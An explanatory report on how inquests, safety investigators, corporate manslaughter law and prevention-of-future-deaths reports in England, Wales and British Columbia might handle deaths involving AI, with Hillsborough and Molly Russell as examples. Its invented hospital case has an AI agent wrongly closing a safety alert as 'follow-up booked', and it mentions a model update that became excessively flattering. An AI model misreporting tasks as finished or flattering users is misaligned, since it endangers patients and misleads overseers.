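# What inquests and corporate manslaughter law can teach about deaths caused by AI systems

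## What happens officially after an unexplained death, and why compare it with an AI failure?

When someone dies violently, or for reasons no doctor can explain, the state investigates. In England and Wales, one death can lead to four separate procedures. A coroner, who is an independent official, establishes how the person died. Safety investigators work out what should change. Prosecutors consider whether anyone committed a crime, and the family may sue for compensation. The people who run these procedures have different powers and limits on what they may conclude.

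Some of the hardest deaths to deal with have no one person to blame. For example, one manager writes a tight rota, another buys cheaper equipment, and the combination kills a patient or a passenger. AI systems now contribute to such decisions too, including in hospitals. It is an open question whether procedures developed for human organisations can deal with deaths to which an AI system contributed.

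### Four responses to a death

According to *Inquests a guide to the essentials* (2022), a set of barristers' notes from 39 Essex Chambers, a coroner must investigate when there is reason to suspect that a death was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody or other state detention. The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 1*, part of a manual for coroners, explains that a coroner may stop after preliminary inquiries, investigate without a hearing, or investigate and hold a public hearing, called an inquest. Section 5 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* sets the questions for the coroner, sometimes with a jury, to answer: who the deceased was, and how, when and where they came by their death. The coroner may not determine criminal or civil liability, or order anyone to pay or to change their practice. The coroner's strongest tool is a prevention-of-future-deaths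 report (PFD report), which they must send to anyone able to reduce a continuing risk of death. The recipient must answer within 56 days.

The Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, from the same manual, warns that the public tends to take an inquest conclusion of "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame. The conclusion is neutral about liability and has no bearing on a later civil claim, so relatives can still win damages.

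British Columbia follows a similar principle. The BC Coroners Service's *Understanding the Role of Coroners Inquests* describes a jury of five to seven people who find facts, assign no fault, and may make recommendations themselves. The service investigates more than 5,000 deaths a year but holds only eight to fourteen inquests, so the chief coroner's choice of cases matters a great deal.

Safety investigators ask what should change. Air, marine and rail accidents each have their own Accident Investigation Branch, an independent state authority. The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 21* explains that the branches' inspectors have immediate and unrestricted access to the site and early access to witnesses. The air branch, the AAIB, says its sole objective is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. It makes recommendations but, according to its *Commercial Air Transport Leaflet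 2019*, it is not a regulator and cannot enforce them.

Healthcare in England has an equivalent, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Its investigators can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak to them, according to HSSIB's *How we investigate*. They address safety recommendations to national organisations, not individual hospitals, ask for a reply within 90 days and publish the replies. They cannot enforce the recommendations. In 2026 the government proposed to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Patient safety managers objected that staff would speak less openly, according to a news item by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). Ministers abandoned the plan in October.

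The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) handles prosecutions, usually after a police investigation. An individual may face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, and an organisation may face one of corporate manslaughter. The corporate offence, under a 2007 Act, requires a gross breach of duty in which senior management's organisation of the activity was a substantial element. *Corporate Manslaughter*, the CPS's guidance to prosecutors, states that a prosecution for this offence in England and Wales needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A court cannot imprison a company, so it imposes a fine, with a guideline range of £180,000 to £20 million depending on the organisation's size. It may also order the organisation to remedy the failing or publicise the conviction. The offence covers NHS trusts, and it covers foreign companies if the fatal harm happened in the UK, which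 matters when a hospital's software comes from abroad.

The dead person's relatives or estate bring the civil claim, and a judge can order a defendant to pay damages. Such claims commonly rest on negligence, the breach of a duty to take reasonable care. The 2007 Act takes its duties from the law of negligence, including those that employers owe their workers and suppliers owe the people who use their goods or services. A prosecutor and a family's lawyer can therefore rely on the same duty and get different results, because the prosecutor has to show that the breach was gross.

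The four procedures overlap, and the rules for handling the overlap vary by field. After an air crash, the coroner will normally wait for the AAIB's report and adopt its account of the cause. But HSSIB's reports are not usually admissible in legal proceedings, so a family could read in one what went wrong in a hospital and be unable to rely on it in court.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute in many different ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

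Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argued that for large organisations in general, it is a mistake to blame only individuals or only the organisation. Blaming only individuals means punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, or letting them "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did.

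Thompson holds that individuals can still be responsible within a big organisation. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance does not excuse someone who was negligent in not knowing. An executive need not have foreseen the particular slip, only that slips of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

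Even when investigators find every contributor and blame each in proportion, the harm is often far larger than the faults added together. To address this gap, Thompson proposes that organisations give named people the job of overseeing and correcting their structure, so that when the next failure happens, someone will have had a duty to foresee it. He also criticises inquiries that ignore individuals altogether. The commission on the September 11 attacks deliberately judged nobody, and he cites a critic who found its assignment of responsibility "imprecise, anodyne and impersonal".

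Computer scientists and ethicists took up the same worry. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised systems in 1996, and she, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues revisited them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes the dilution of responsibility among teams inside one organisation from the gaps in responsibility between organisations along a supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) addresses those gaps, drawing on earlier interviews with engineers which suggested that people who build one component take responsibility for it and may overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

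### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as software, accounts or machines. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. According to *AI agents in clinical practice*, earlier medical software gave a person something to look at, whereas agents turn information into actions. If a user asks for clinics, an older tool produces a list of contacts, while an agent can also call the clinics and check the user's calendar. For anyone investigating a death, this means a step where a human once had to decide may be missing.

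The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. One company can be both. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI harms, defines a developer as anyone responsible for producing all or part of a system, so a single product can have several. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the database's 962 incidents and finds that accountability was no better when the parties could be identified. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown makers led to the greatest demand for new laws. The database depends on press coverage, so the pattern may not hold for AI failures in general.

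How much hospitals let AI agents do by themselves is less clear than the marketing implies. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health, an American hospital group, continuously review the patient lists of primary care providers, and that Duke Health plans to use agents to handle scheduling requests in cardiology. Yet *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that healthcare agents in practice work under near-total human oversight and that companies promise more than their products do. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected an awkward arrangement in which the AI takes over tasks while staff remain responsible for monitoring it and dealing with the consequences. A realistic example of a fatal failure should therefore include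 a human who could have stepped in.

### An invented case: the closed alert

The hospital, the companies and the death in this case are all invented.

An NHS hospital in England buys an AI agent from a software vendor to manage follow-up alerts, the reminders its records system raises when someone needs to act on a test result. The vendor built the agent on a language model that another company develops. The hospital is the deployer, and the vendor and the model company are both developers.

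A 61-year-old woman takes an arthritis drug that in rare cases damages the bone marrow. A routine blood test shows her white cells falling, and the system raises an alert to repeat the test within a week and consider stopping the drug. The AI agent finds a blood test already booked in her record, matches it to the alert and closes the alert with the note "follow-up booked". That test is a cholesterol check seven weeks away. She keeps taking the drug, and nineteen days later she dies of an infection her body cannot fight.

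Four decisions lie behind the closure:

- The model developer had replaced its model with a newer version that did better on almost every test, medical ones included, and had advised customers to run their own checks before relying on it. The new version was also slightly more likely to treat a task as finished. Nobody had measured that.
- The vendor's product lead had let the agent close alerts without asking a human first. In trials, clinicians had approved 98 of every 100 closures that the agent proposed, and had complained about the interruptions. Closed alerts still went onto a daily list, from which staff could reopen them.
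- The hospital's purchasing board had bought the product after a three-month pilot in which the agent missed fewer follow-ups than staff had. The pilot used the older version of the model. The board accepted a contract that allowed updates without a fresh pilot, as its other software contracts did.
- The clinician on duty saw the entry on the daily list among sixty others, read "follow-up booked" and did not open the record. The hospital's guidance told staff to open only those entries that the agent had marked as doubtful.

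Each of the four could have defended their decision to a sensible colleague that week, but the woman might have lived if any one of them had decided differently. The model developer's part in her death partly resembles a real case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected a combination of training changes that "had looked beneficial individually".

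A prescribed drug contributed to the death, so a coroner would have reason to suspect that the death was unnatural and would have to investigate. HSSIB might examine AI agents and alerts across the health service. The police and the CPS might look at the hospital trust, the two companies or the clinician, and the family could sue.

### The comparison

Much of this case would be familiar to the officials involved. Hospitals relied on outside suppliers and overstretched staff before they had AI agents, and the law has already adapted at least once to fault spread across many people. Before the 2007 Act, the CPS explains, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if a senior individual who could be said to embody it was personally guilty. The Act changed the focus to how the organisation as a whole managed the activity. This report tests the idea that institutions with this history have something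 to teach about deaths to which AI contributes, and that AI may also add difficulties they have not met.

One possible new difficulty is that an organisation using an AI system may be unaware of risks its suppliers built in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. The second reason applies to the invented case, and arguably the third does too. The hospital could not have learned of the model's tendency to treat tasks as finished by asking its developer, which did not know of it either.

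Another is that no person closed the alert. When a nurse closes one by mistake, an investigator can ask the nurse why. Here any explanation would be in the agent's logs and in documents that the vendor and the model developer hold.

Once the facts are known, the next question is how to divide responsibility. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) notes that the American Medical Association has proposed sharing it among the developers, the hospital and the clinician. Prosecutors cannot simply do that. Where several organisations work in a chain, prosecutors have to consider separately whether each one owed the dead person a duty and whether its own breach was gross. A death that followed four defensible decisions may involve no gross breach.

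Other machines may raise the same kinds of problems as AI. An infusion pump with faulty software also acts without a person deciding at that moment, and its manufacturer also keeps the design documents. So if officials fail to assign responsibility for a death involving AI, that is weak evidence that AI is the reason unless the same officials, with the same powers, do better on a comparable death without AI.

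## How does an inquest find out how someone died without deciding who is liable?

The death in the invented hospital case would reach a coroner even if nobody suspected the AI agent. Section 1 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* applies when a coroner learns that a body lies in their area and has reason to suspect one of the listed kinds of death, and suspicion is a low threshold. Because the coroner's authority depends on where the body is, it does not matter at this stage if a company involved has its offices and servers in another country, but it matters a good deal once the coroner wants that company's documents.

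The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the current procedure as inquisitorial, in which the coroner gathers the evidence and nobody is there to prove a case against anyone else. A coroner who is satisfied about the cause of death may end the investigation without a hearing, unless the person died in state detention or the coroner still suspects a violent or unnatural death. A death from a prescribed drug would therefore normally go to a hearing.

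### Who takes part, and what the coroner can demand

Close relatives are interested persons by right. So is anyone who may have caused or contributed to the death, or whose employee or agent may have done so, and the coroner can add others with a sufficient interest. In the hospital case, the trust, the clinician and the vendor would be interested persons, and so would the model developer if the coroner knew about the update. An AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person acting for someone else, but the companies can qualify through their own acts and omissions. Interested persons can ask for the relevant documents and question the witnesses, but unlike the parties to a trial, they cannot make speeches about the facts.

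The coroner decides which evidence to call. Under Schedule 5 of the Act, they can send a notice requiring someone to attend and testify or to hand over documents. The standard form, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Appendix 10.2 Schedule 5 notice Requiring evidence to be given or produced* (2025), also lets the coroner demand objects for inspection, examination or testing. A recipient who thinks the demand unreasonable can object, and the coroner may then vary or withdraw it. Anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to £1,000. Deliberately distorting evidence is a criminal offence. Witnesses may refuse to answer questions that would tend to incriminate them.

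The fine is small, but a more serious weakness is that the coroner has to know what to ask for. The woman's medical notes would not mention a model update. If the coroner asked the trust for its policy on alerts, the trust would send one that looked sensible. A notice also cannot produce a measurement that nobody made, such as how often the new model wrongly treats tasks as finished. The power to demand things for testing might help, but it is unclear whether it extends to a language model running on a company's servers.

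Coroners usually sit without a jury. They must call one when someone dies in state detention and the death is violent, unnatural or unexplained, when a police officer's act or omission led to the death, or when the cause was an accident, poisoning or disease that must by law be reported to the authorities. The last category covers many deaths at work, so a coroner would probably have to call a jury if a warehouse robot killed a worker. The coroner probably wouldn't have to in the case of the closed alert, but could choose to. A jury has seven to eleven members, and the coroner can accept a majority decision if no more than two disagree.

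### Proof and causation

In 2020 the Supreme Court held, by three to two, that a coroner or jury needs only to find a conclusion more likely than not, whatever that conclusion is. The case concerned James Maughan, a prisoner who died by hanging. Until then, a coroner or jury had to be sure before concluding that a death was suicide or unlawful killing, as a criminal court must be before it convicts. The majority reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal proceeding and that too high a standard would hide suicides from which others could learn. The ruling also made it easier for an inquest and a criminal court to reach different conclusions about the same death.

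An act or omission counts as a cause if the coroner finds it more likely than not that it contributed to the death more than minimally, negligibly or trivially. It need not be the main cause. This should suit a death with many contributors, since the coroner can record several causes without ranking them.

Asking whether something probably contributed to the death works well for the closure itself. Had the alert stayed open, someone would probably have repeated the blood test and stopped the drug. The test works less well for the decisions behind the closure, because some of them only changed the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model would have wrongly closed two alerts in every thousand, and that the new one makes the same mistakes plus one more. The update then accounts for one wrongful closure in three, so a coroner with only those figures could not find that it probably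 contributed to this one. In general, if an update raises the error rate from r₀ to r₁, it accounts for (r₁ − r₀)/r₁ of the errors, which is more than half only when the rate has more than doubled.

The vendor could make a similar argument. It let the agent close alerts without asking a human, but clinicians in the trials had approved 98% of closures, so perhaps they would have approved this one too. Each contributor could escape a finding this way, even though together they caused the death. Evidence about the particular case might still support a finding. If the vendor reran the woman's record through the old model a hundred times and it left the alert open every time, the coroner would not have to rely on the averages.

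### What the coroner or jury may write down

The Chief Coroner distinguishes the "findings" needed to register the death from the "determinations" that answer the four questions. The coroner or jury first decides the facts, then uses them to give a short account of how the person died, and then gives a conclusion. A short-form conclusion is a standard label, such as accident or misadventure, natural causes, suicide, road traffic collision or unlawful killing. If the evidence does not establish any of these, the conclusion is "open". A narrative conclusion is a few sentences in the coroner's or jury's own words, and may replace the label or accompany it. Either kind of conclusion may include a finding of neglect, which means a gross failure to provide basic care, including medical attention, to a dependent person. The failure must have a clear and direct causal connection with the death.

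Under section 10 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a determination must not be framed so "as to appear to determine" civil liability, or criminal liability "on the part of a named person". The bar on civil liability is absolute, so a jury could not write that "the hospital's negligence" killed the woman, or even that somebody's negligence did. The bar on criminal liability applies only to named persons, which includes companies.

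An inquest can still reach a conclusion of unlawful killing. The coroner or jury must find every element of murder, manslaughter (including corporate manslaughter) or infanticide, but must not name the culprit, even if everyone at the hearing knows who it is. If it appears during the hearing that someone may face a homicide charge, the coroner must adjourn and notify the Director of Public Prosecutions. If the inquest resumes after a criminal trial, its conclusion must not contradict the trial's result.

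The ban on deciding liability applies to the wording of the determination. A coroner can still ask a product manager why the vendor removed the confirmation step, and a family can use the answers in deciding whether to sue. Most of the discussion of fault happens in the evidence, though critics of inquests sometimes treat the ban as if it prevented that discussion.

### When human rights law widens the question

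The word "how" in the Act has a narrow meaning and a wide one. In *Jamieson*, a 1994 prison suicide case, the Court of Appeal held that it meant "by what means". Under that reading, a narrative should be brief, neutral and factual, and express no judgment or opinion. For the hospital case, it might state that software closed an alert calling for a repeat blood test, that nobody repeated the test, and that the patient kept taking the drug.

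Ten years later, in *Middleton*, the House of Lords held that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life, sometimes requires more. The 2009 Act now provides that, where a Convention right requires it, "how" includes the circumstances in which the person died. The jury may then reach what the judges called "a judgmental conclusion of a factual nature", for instance that precautions were inadequate. The coroner may also let the jury record a failing that only possibly contributed to the death.

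The wide meaning applies more or less automatically when state agents kill someone, or when a prisoner or compulsorily detained patient dies violently or unnaturally. In other cases there must be an arguable case that a public body breached its own duty to protect life, either by lacking an adequate system for doing so or by failing to act on a real and immediate risk to a person that it knew or should have known about. Ordinary medical mistakes in an NHS hospital do not qualify. The woman's family would have to argue that the trust's system for handling alerts was itself defective. They could point to the guidance that told staff not to open most entries, and the trust could answer that in its pilot the agent missed fewer follow-ups than staff did.

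A private company owes no duty under Article 2. If someone dies at home after using a consumer chatbot, and no public body was involved, the inquest will normally ask only by what means they died. To widen it, the family would need to show an arguable failure by the state, such as a regulator that ignored a danger to that person, or the lack of any effective legal protection against a known hazard. Showing that the rules could have been better would not be enough. Companies doing the state's work are treated differently, so a death in a privately run prison counts as a death in custody. But the courts have been reluctant to require wider inquests in borderline cases. In *Maguire* (2023) the Supreme Court held that an ordinary inquest was sufficient for a woman with Down's syndrome who fell ill in a care home run by a charity, even though the state had authorised her confinement there.

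The narrower question restricts an inquest's conclusion more than its evidence, since a coroner has broad discretion over what to investigate in either kind of inquest and can still raise concerns in a PFD report. When the state is implicated, it is much easier to get into the official record how a model update, a product decision and a purchasing contract combined to kill someone, and whether each was adequate. This distinction seems arbitrary for deaths involving AI, because the same product could kill one person in a prison and another at home in the same way.

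### British Columbia's juries

British Columbia has no such threshold. According to the BC Coroners Service, the chief coroner may call an inquest when the public has an interest in knowing the circumstances, and when the death resulted from a dangerous practice or circumstance and recommendations could prevent similar deaths. Neither condition requires state involvement. The law requires an inquest for deaths in police custody, and the responsible minister can order one in the public interest. The chief coroner also reviews certain other deaths, such as non-natural deaths at work, to decide whether to hold an inquest.

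At an inquest in British Columbia, a lawyer called inquest counsel questions each witness first, followed by the participants' lawyers and then any jurors who have questions. Most inquests take three to ten days. The jury answers the usual questions, plus "by what means", and classifies the death. It may not make any finding that implies legal responsibility, which is a stricter rule than the English one. One of the classifications is "homicide", but unlike "unlawful killing", it is a neutral term for a death caused by another person's act.

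In British Columbia, the jury's recommendations are part of its verdict, which the coroners service usually publishes on the last day of the inquest. In England and Wales the jury makes no recommendations, and the coroner has the duty to warn. The Canadian arrangement gives the public a direct say in what should change, on any subject the evidence supports, without anyone first having to establish that a public body failed. But families cannot count on getting an inquest. An English coroner who suspected from the closed alert that a death was unnatural would have to hold one, while the chief coroner in British Columbia could decline. Inquests in British Columbia also often come years after the death, because other investigations and legal proceedings have to finish first.

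### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989, during a football match at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield, a crush in a standing area behind one goal fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. At the first inquests, in 1990 and 1991, the coroner, Stefan Popper, refused to hear evidence about events after 3.15 pm because he reasoned that everyone who died had already suffered injuries they could not survive. In March 1991 the jury concluded, by nine to two, that the deaths were accidental.

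That cut-off, which rested on medical evidence that turned out to be wrong, ruled out the question of whether the emergency services could have saved anyone. In 2012 the Hillsborough Independent Panel, which the government had set up to oversee the release of official documents, reported that as many as 41 of the dead might have survived with better care and that police had altered officers' statements to remove criticism of the policing. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, summarises the panel's finding as a cover-up in which police blamed the supporters for the police's own mistakes. That December the High Court quashed the accident verdicts and ordered fresh inquests because of the new medical evidence and the doubts about the police evidence.

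The new hearings ran from March 2014 to April 2016. The coroner, Sir John Goldring, gave the jurors fourteen questions. Most were about whether any "error or omission" by a particular body, or at a particular stage, had caused or contributed to the danger or the deaths. This wording let the jurors consider the organisations one at a time without deciding civil liability.

The jurors found such failings in the police's planning, crowd control and response to the crush, in the ambulance service's response, in the safety certification of the ground, and in Sheffield Wednesday Football Club's preparations for the match. They found that the club's engineers should have done more to detect and advise on unsafe features of the stadium. They found only that the club's conduct on the day may have contributed, because its officials should have asked for a delay to the kick-off. They found that the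 supporters' behaviour had played no part.

The jury also concluded, by seven to two, that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The jurors had to be sure of this, because the inquest came before the Supreme Court's decision in Maughan's case. Their conclusion depended on finding gross negligence by the match commander, David Duckenfield, though they did not name him. Prosecutors then charged him with manslaughter. One jury failed to agree, and in November 2019 another acquitted him. The two results are legally compatible, because the inquest convicted nobody. Many of the families still thought the results contradicted each other, and it is hard to see how a bar on *appearing* to determine liability could have prevented that when everyone knew whose conduct the jurors had considered.

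The 2016 jury dealt with 96 deaths. The 97th victim, Andrew Devine, died in July 2021 from complications of the brain damage he suffered in the crush (Alton, 2026, *The Hillsborough Bill*), and a coroner reached the same conclusion about his death as the jury had about the others.

Hillsborough is the best evidence that an inquest can map a failure across several organisations, although it took 27 years to do so. The legal questions were much the same in 1991 as in 2016, but the 2016 jury had documents the first jury never saw, because a specially created panel had extracted them. The coroner's ordinary powers did not expose the altered statements. For anyone hoping that an inquest will work out what happened inside an AI company, that limitation is probably a more important lesson than the quality of the jury's final answers.

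### A duty to volunteer the truth

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, is meant to fix this problem by putting public authorities and officials under a duty of candour and assistance in inquests and public inquiries. Hillsborough Law Now's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill 2025* (2025), a campaign briefing, traces the bill to a project the families began as the 2016 inquests ended.

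The Ministry of Justice describes a duty with two stages. An authority that has grounds to believe its acts may be relevant must tell the investigation without being asked. Once the coroner issues a direction, the authority must supply the relevant information, point out whatever is likely to be especially significant, correct its own errors, and normally set out its position in a statement. The coroner must normally also send a direction to the head of the organisation, who becomes personally answerable for compliance. Someone who breaches the duty intending to impede the investigation could go to prison for up to two years, though recklessness is enough if the breach is a failure to assist.

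The duty helps when a coroner does not know what to ask for. It does not give access to new kinds of material, because it cannot compel disclosure of anything the 2009 Act already protects, such as legally privileged documents.

As of early December 2026, the Bill is not law. The Commons approved it on 14 July, when Lawless reported that it would become law after the Lords approved it "in the coming weeks". The Lords debated it at second reading on 1 September. On 26 November, UK Parliament's official progress page, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), still listed it as before the Lords, with a current text dated 21 October. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, a page by the law reform charity JUSTICE, includes a briefing for the Lords report stage in December. Peers could still change the details, and what follows describes the Bill as it arrived from the Commons in July.

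Clause 4 extends the duty to private bodies, which could include AI companies, in two situations. One is where the company had a direct contract to provide services to a public authority, and its service in relation to the incident had a significant impact on the public. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a supplier of defective software in a case like the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters. In *Clause 4*, Davies-Jones (2025), then the responsible minister, told the committee examining the Bill that the provisions aimed to capture "the equivalents of Fujitsu", the company that supplied Horizon.

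So the vendor in the hospital case would very likely be subject to the duty, and would have to tell the coroner about the model update. The duty may not reach the model developer, because its contract is with the vendor. Davies-Jones defended this narrower duty as proportionate when responding to an amendment that would have added subcontractors. In *Clause 4*, Munt (2025), a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that a contractor at the top of a chain cannot speak for one two or three tiers down, where the whistleblowers may be. She also asked what would happen when the head office is abroad. Both points apply especially well to AI products, since many vendors build on a model that another company, often an American one, develops and updates.

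The other situation in clause 4, which needs no public contract, is where the company had a responsibility under health and safety legislation, towards the public or its own workers, in connection with the incident. Employers in Great Britain must, so far as is reasonably practicable, run their businesses without exposing members of the public to risks to their health or safety, and a family might argue that this covers a developer whose chatbot endangers its users. That would be an ambitious argument, since inspectors mostly apply the law to physical workplaces and activities, and a developer operating from abroad would dispute that it applies at all. A company operating a delivery robot or a driverless vehicle on British streets would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply.

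A private organisation may also count as a public authority because it performs public functions. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that the duty would then cover only those functions, and that nobody could use it to demand information about the organisation's private ones. A company that ran a triage service for the NHS and also sold a consumer health app might therefore owe candour about the triage service but not the app, even if both used the same model.

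The Bill draws a similar line for legal aid. Bereaved families would get free legal representation, whatever their means, at any inquest where a public authority is an interested person. According to the government's summary, *Hillsborough Law Bill*, public authorities would also have to keep their own spending on lawyers at inquests necessary and proportionate. The woman's family would qualify because the hospital is an NHS trust. If she had died at home after taking advice from a consumer chatbot, and no public authority was an interested person, her family would have to rely on the existing rules, which provide legal aid for representation at inquests only in exceptional cases. The company could spend as much as it liked on lawyers.

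## What must happen after a coroner warns of future deaths, and does it work?

Coroners in England and Wales use prevention of future deaths (PFD) reports to help protect other people, since an inquest conclusion only records how one person died. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No.5 Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2013), which the Chief Coroner issued when the present system began, a bereaved family wants to be able to say that at least it shouldn't happen to somebody else. Since July 2013 coroners have had to write a report whenever the legal test is met, whereas under the earlier Rule 43 they could choose whether to write one.

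### The duty to report

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 5 to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* sets out when a coroner must report a danger. The investigation must reveal something that makes the coroner concerned that a danger to other people's lives will arise or persist, and the coroner must think that someone should act to prevent, remove or reduce it. The coroner then "must report the matter" to a person who they believe may have power to act, which can be a company or a government department.

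The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, the Chief Coroner's current guidance to coroners, describes the threshold for concern as relatively low, and the danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation. After the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, the coroner raised the survivors' need for mental health support. In the invented case of the closed alert, the coroner could therefore report the model update as a danger to other patients even if they could not find that it probably contributed to the woman's death.

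Coroners must use their judgement to decide whether anyone should act. In a 2022 case, the High Court accepted that two coroners could reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts. A coroner may also consider whether there is any realistic prospect of the recipient acting, including whether it has the money. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026), coroners in London issued reports in about 3% of the inquests they concluded that year, against 1% in the East Midlands, and three coroner areas issued none. Differences in local deaths may explain some of this variation, but differences between coroners probably do too.

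A coroner has no reason to report a danger that somebody has already removed, so organisations have an incentive to fix problems before the inquest ends. This may be one of the most useful effects of the duty, though it doesn't show up in counts of reports. However, one organisation's fix may leave others exposed. If the hospital trust made its AI agent ask a human before closing alerts, the trust's patients would be safer, but other hospitals might still be using the vendor's original settings. In such cases, the Chief Coroner advises coroners to consider writing to a national or regulatory body.

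The duty does not entitle a coroner to go looking for dangers. The courts have described PFD reports as "ancillary to the inquest procedure and not its mainspring", and a coroner should not prolong an inquest to hear evidence relevant only to a possible report. So if the model developer's testing was not relevant to how the woman died, the coroner would probably never hear about it.

### What the report and the reply must contain

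Regulations 28 and 29 of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013 govern the procedure. Under regulation 28, the coroner must consider all the relevant evidence before reporting, so most reports follow the inquest. A coroner can report sooner if the danger is urgent and more evidence about it is unlikely. The Chief Coroner expects reports to go out within ten working days of the inquest's end. They should be short and neutral, with a paragraph or two about the death followed by the specific concerns. The coroner copies each report to the Chief Coroner, who publishes most of them, and can send it to anyone else who may find it useful.

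The recipient has 56 days to reply, and Regulation 29 lets the coroner extend this. The reply must either describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing, so the recipient can lawfully refuse to act if it gives reasons.

Coroners may say what worries them but not how to fix it. They can ask a hospital to review a procedure, but not tell it what the review should conclude. This is partly because the 2009 Act forbids coroners to express opinions on most matters beyond the questions an inquest must answer. A coroner has also usually heard evidence about only one death, while the recipient should know what a change would cost and what else it might break. In the hospital case, the obvious remedy of making the agent ask a human before it closes any alert might not work. Clinicians had complained about those interruptions, and a doctor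 who clicks "approve" sixty times a day may stop reading the requests.

In *Prevention without power*, two lawyers at TLT argue that this restraint often leads to inaction, especially when a change faces political, operational or budgetary obstacles. They note that coroners in Australia and New Zealand can make formal recommendations. It is easier to answer a general concern by describing existing policies than to answer a request for a particular change.

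### When nobody replies

A recipient who ignores a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report breaks the law but faces no penalty, whereas a witness who ignores a coroner's demand for evidence risks a fine. The coroner cannot chase the reply, because their job ends when they send the report. They can write to the family, in neutral terms, to explain that the recipient is in breach and that the coroner has no authority to do more. They can copy that letter to the recipient, which might prompt an answer. If a reply is vague or inadequate, the coroner may forward it to a regulator but may not ask for more detail.

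The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, has defended these limits on the ground that coroners are "judges, not regulators", according to *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), a review of the system by the law firm Clyde & Co. Her alternative to a penalty is to publish the names of organisations that have not replied, which her office has done since the start of 2025, updating the list every six months.

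The coroner does not have to consult the recipient before issuing a report and cannot withdraw one, even after realising that it rests on a misunderstanding. A recipient who disagrees can only say so in its reply.

### The Molly Russell report

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. Malay Mail (2023) reported that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the six months before her death, and that 2,100 of them related to depression, self-harm or suicide. The inquest ended on 30 September 2022, nearly five years after she died. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had been suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

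Two weeks later, on 13 October, he sent a PFD report to Meta (which owns Instagram), Pinterest, Snap (which owns Snapchat), Twitter and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In it, Walker, in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of material, some of which Molly had not asked for. He considered it likely that what she saw had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He listed six concerns:

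- Platforms did not separate adults from children.
- They did not verify age when a user signed up.
- They did not control content to suit the user's age.
- They used algorithms to provide content together with adverts.
- Parents could not see or control what their child was viewing.
- Parents could not link their own account to the child's in order to monitor it.

He also recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new legislation, and suggested that the platforms consider regulating themselves in the meantime. Under the Chief Coroner's current guidance, a report should not contain recommendations.

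Meta's reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (6 December 2022), mostly describes what Instagram already did. New users under 18 in the UK had private accounts by default, and teenagers could not choose the least restrictive setting for sensitive recommendations. If their child agreed, parents could see which accounts the child followed and limit time on the app. Meta did not propose a separate platform for teenagers. It was testing several other measures and hoped to launch some "soon", but set no dates.

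Snap (2022) also relied mainly on existing features. That summer it had introduced Family Centre, which showed parents whom their teenager was messaging but not the content of the messages, and it promised additional controls "in the coming months". Snap argued that age checks were best done in Apple's and Google's app stores, and that phone sellers and mobile networks could help too. That may be good engineering advice, but it also illustrates the problem of many hands, because each company can plausibly say that another is better placed to act.

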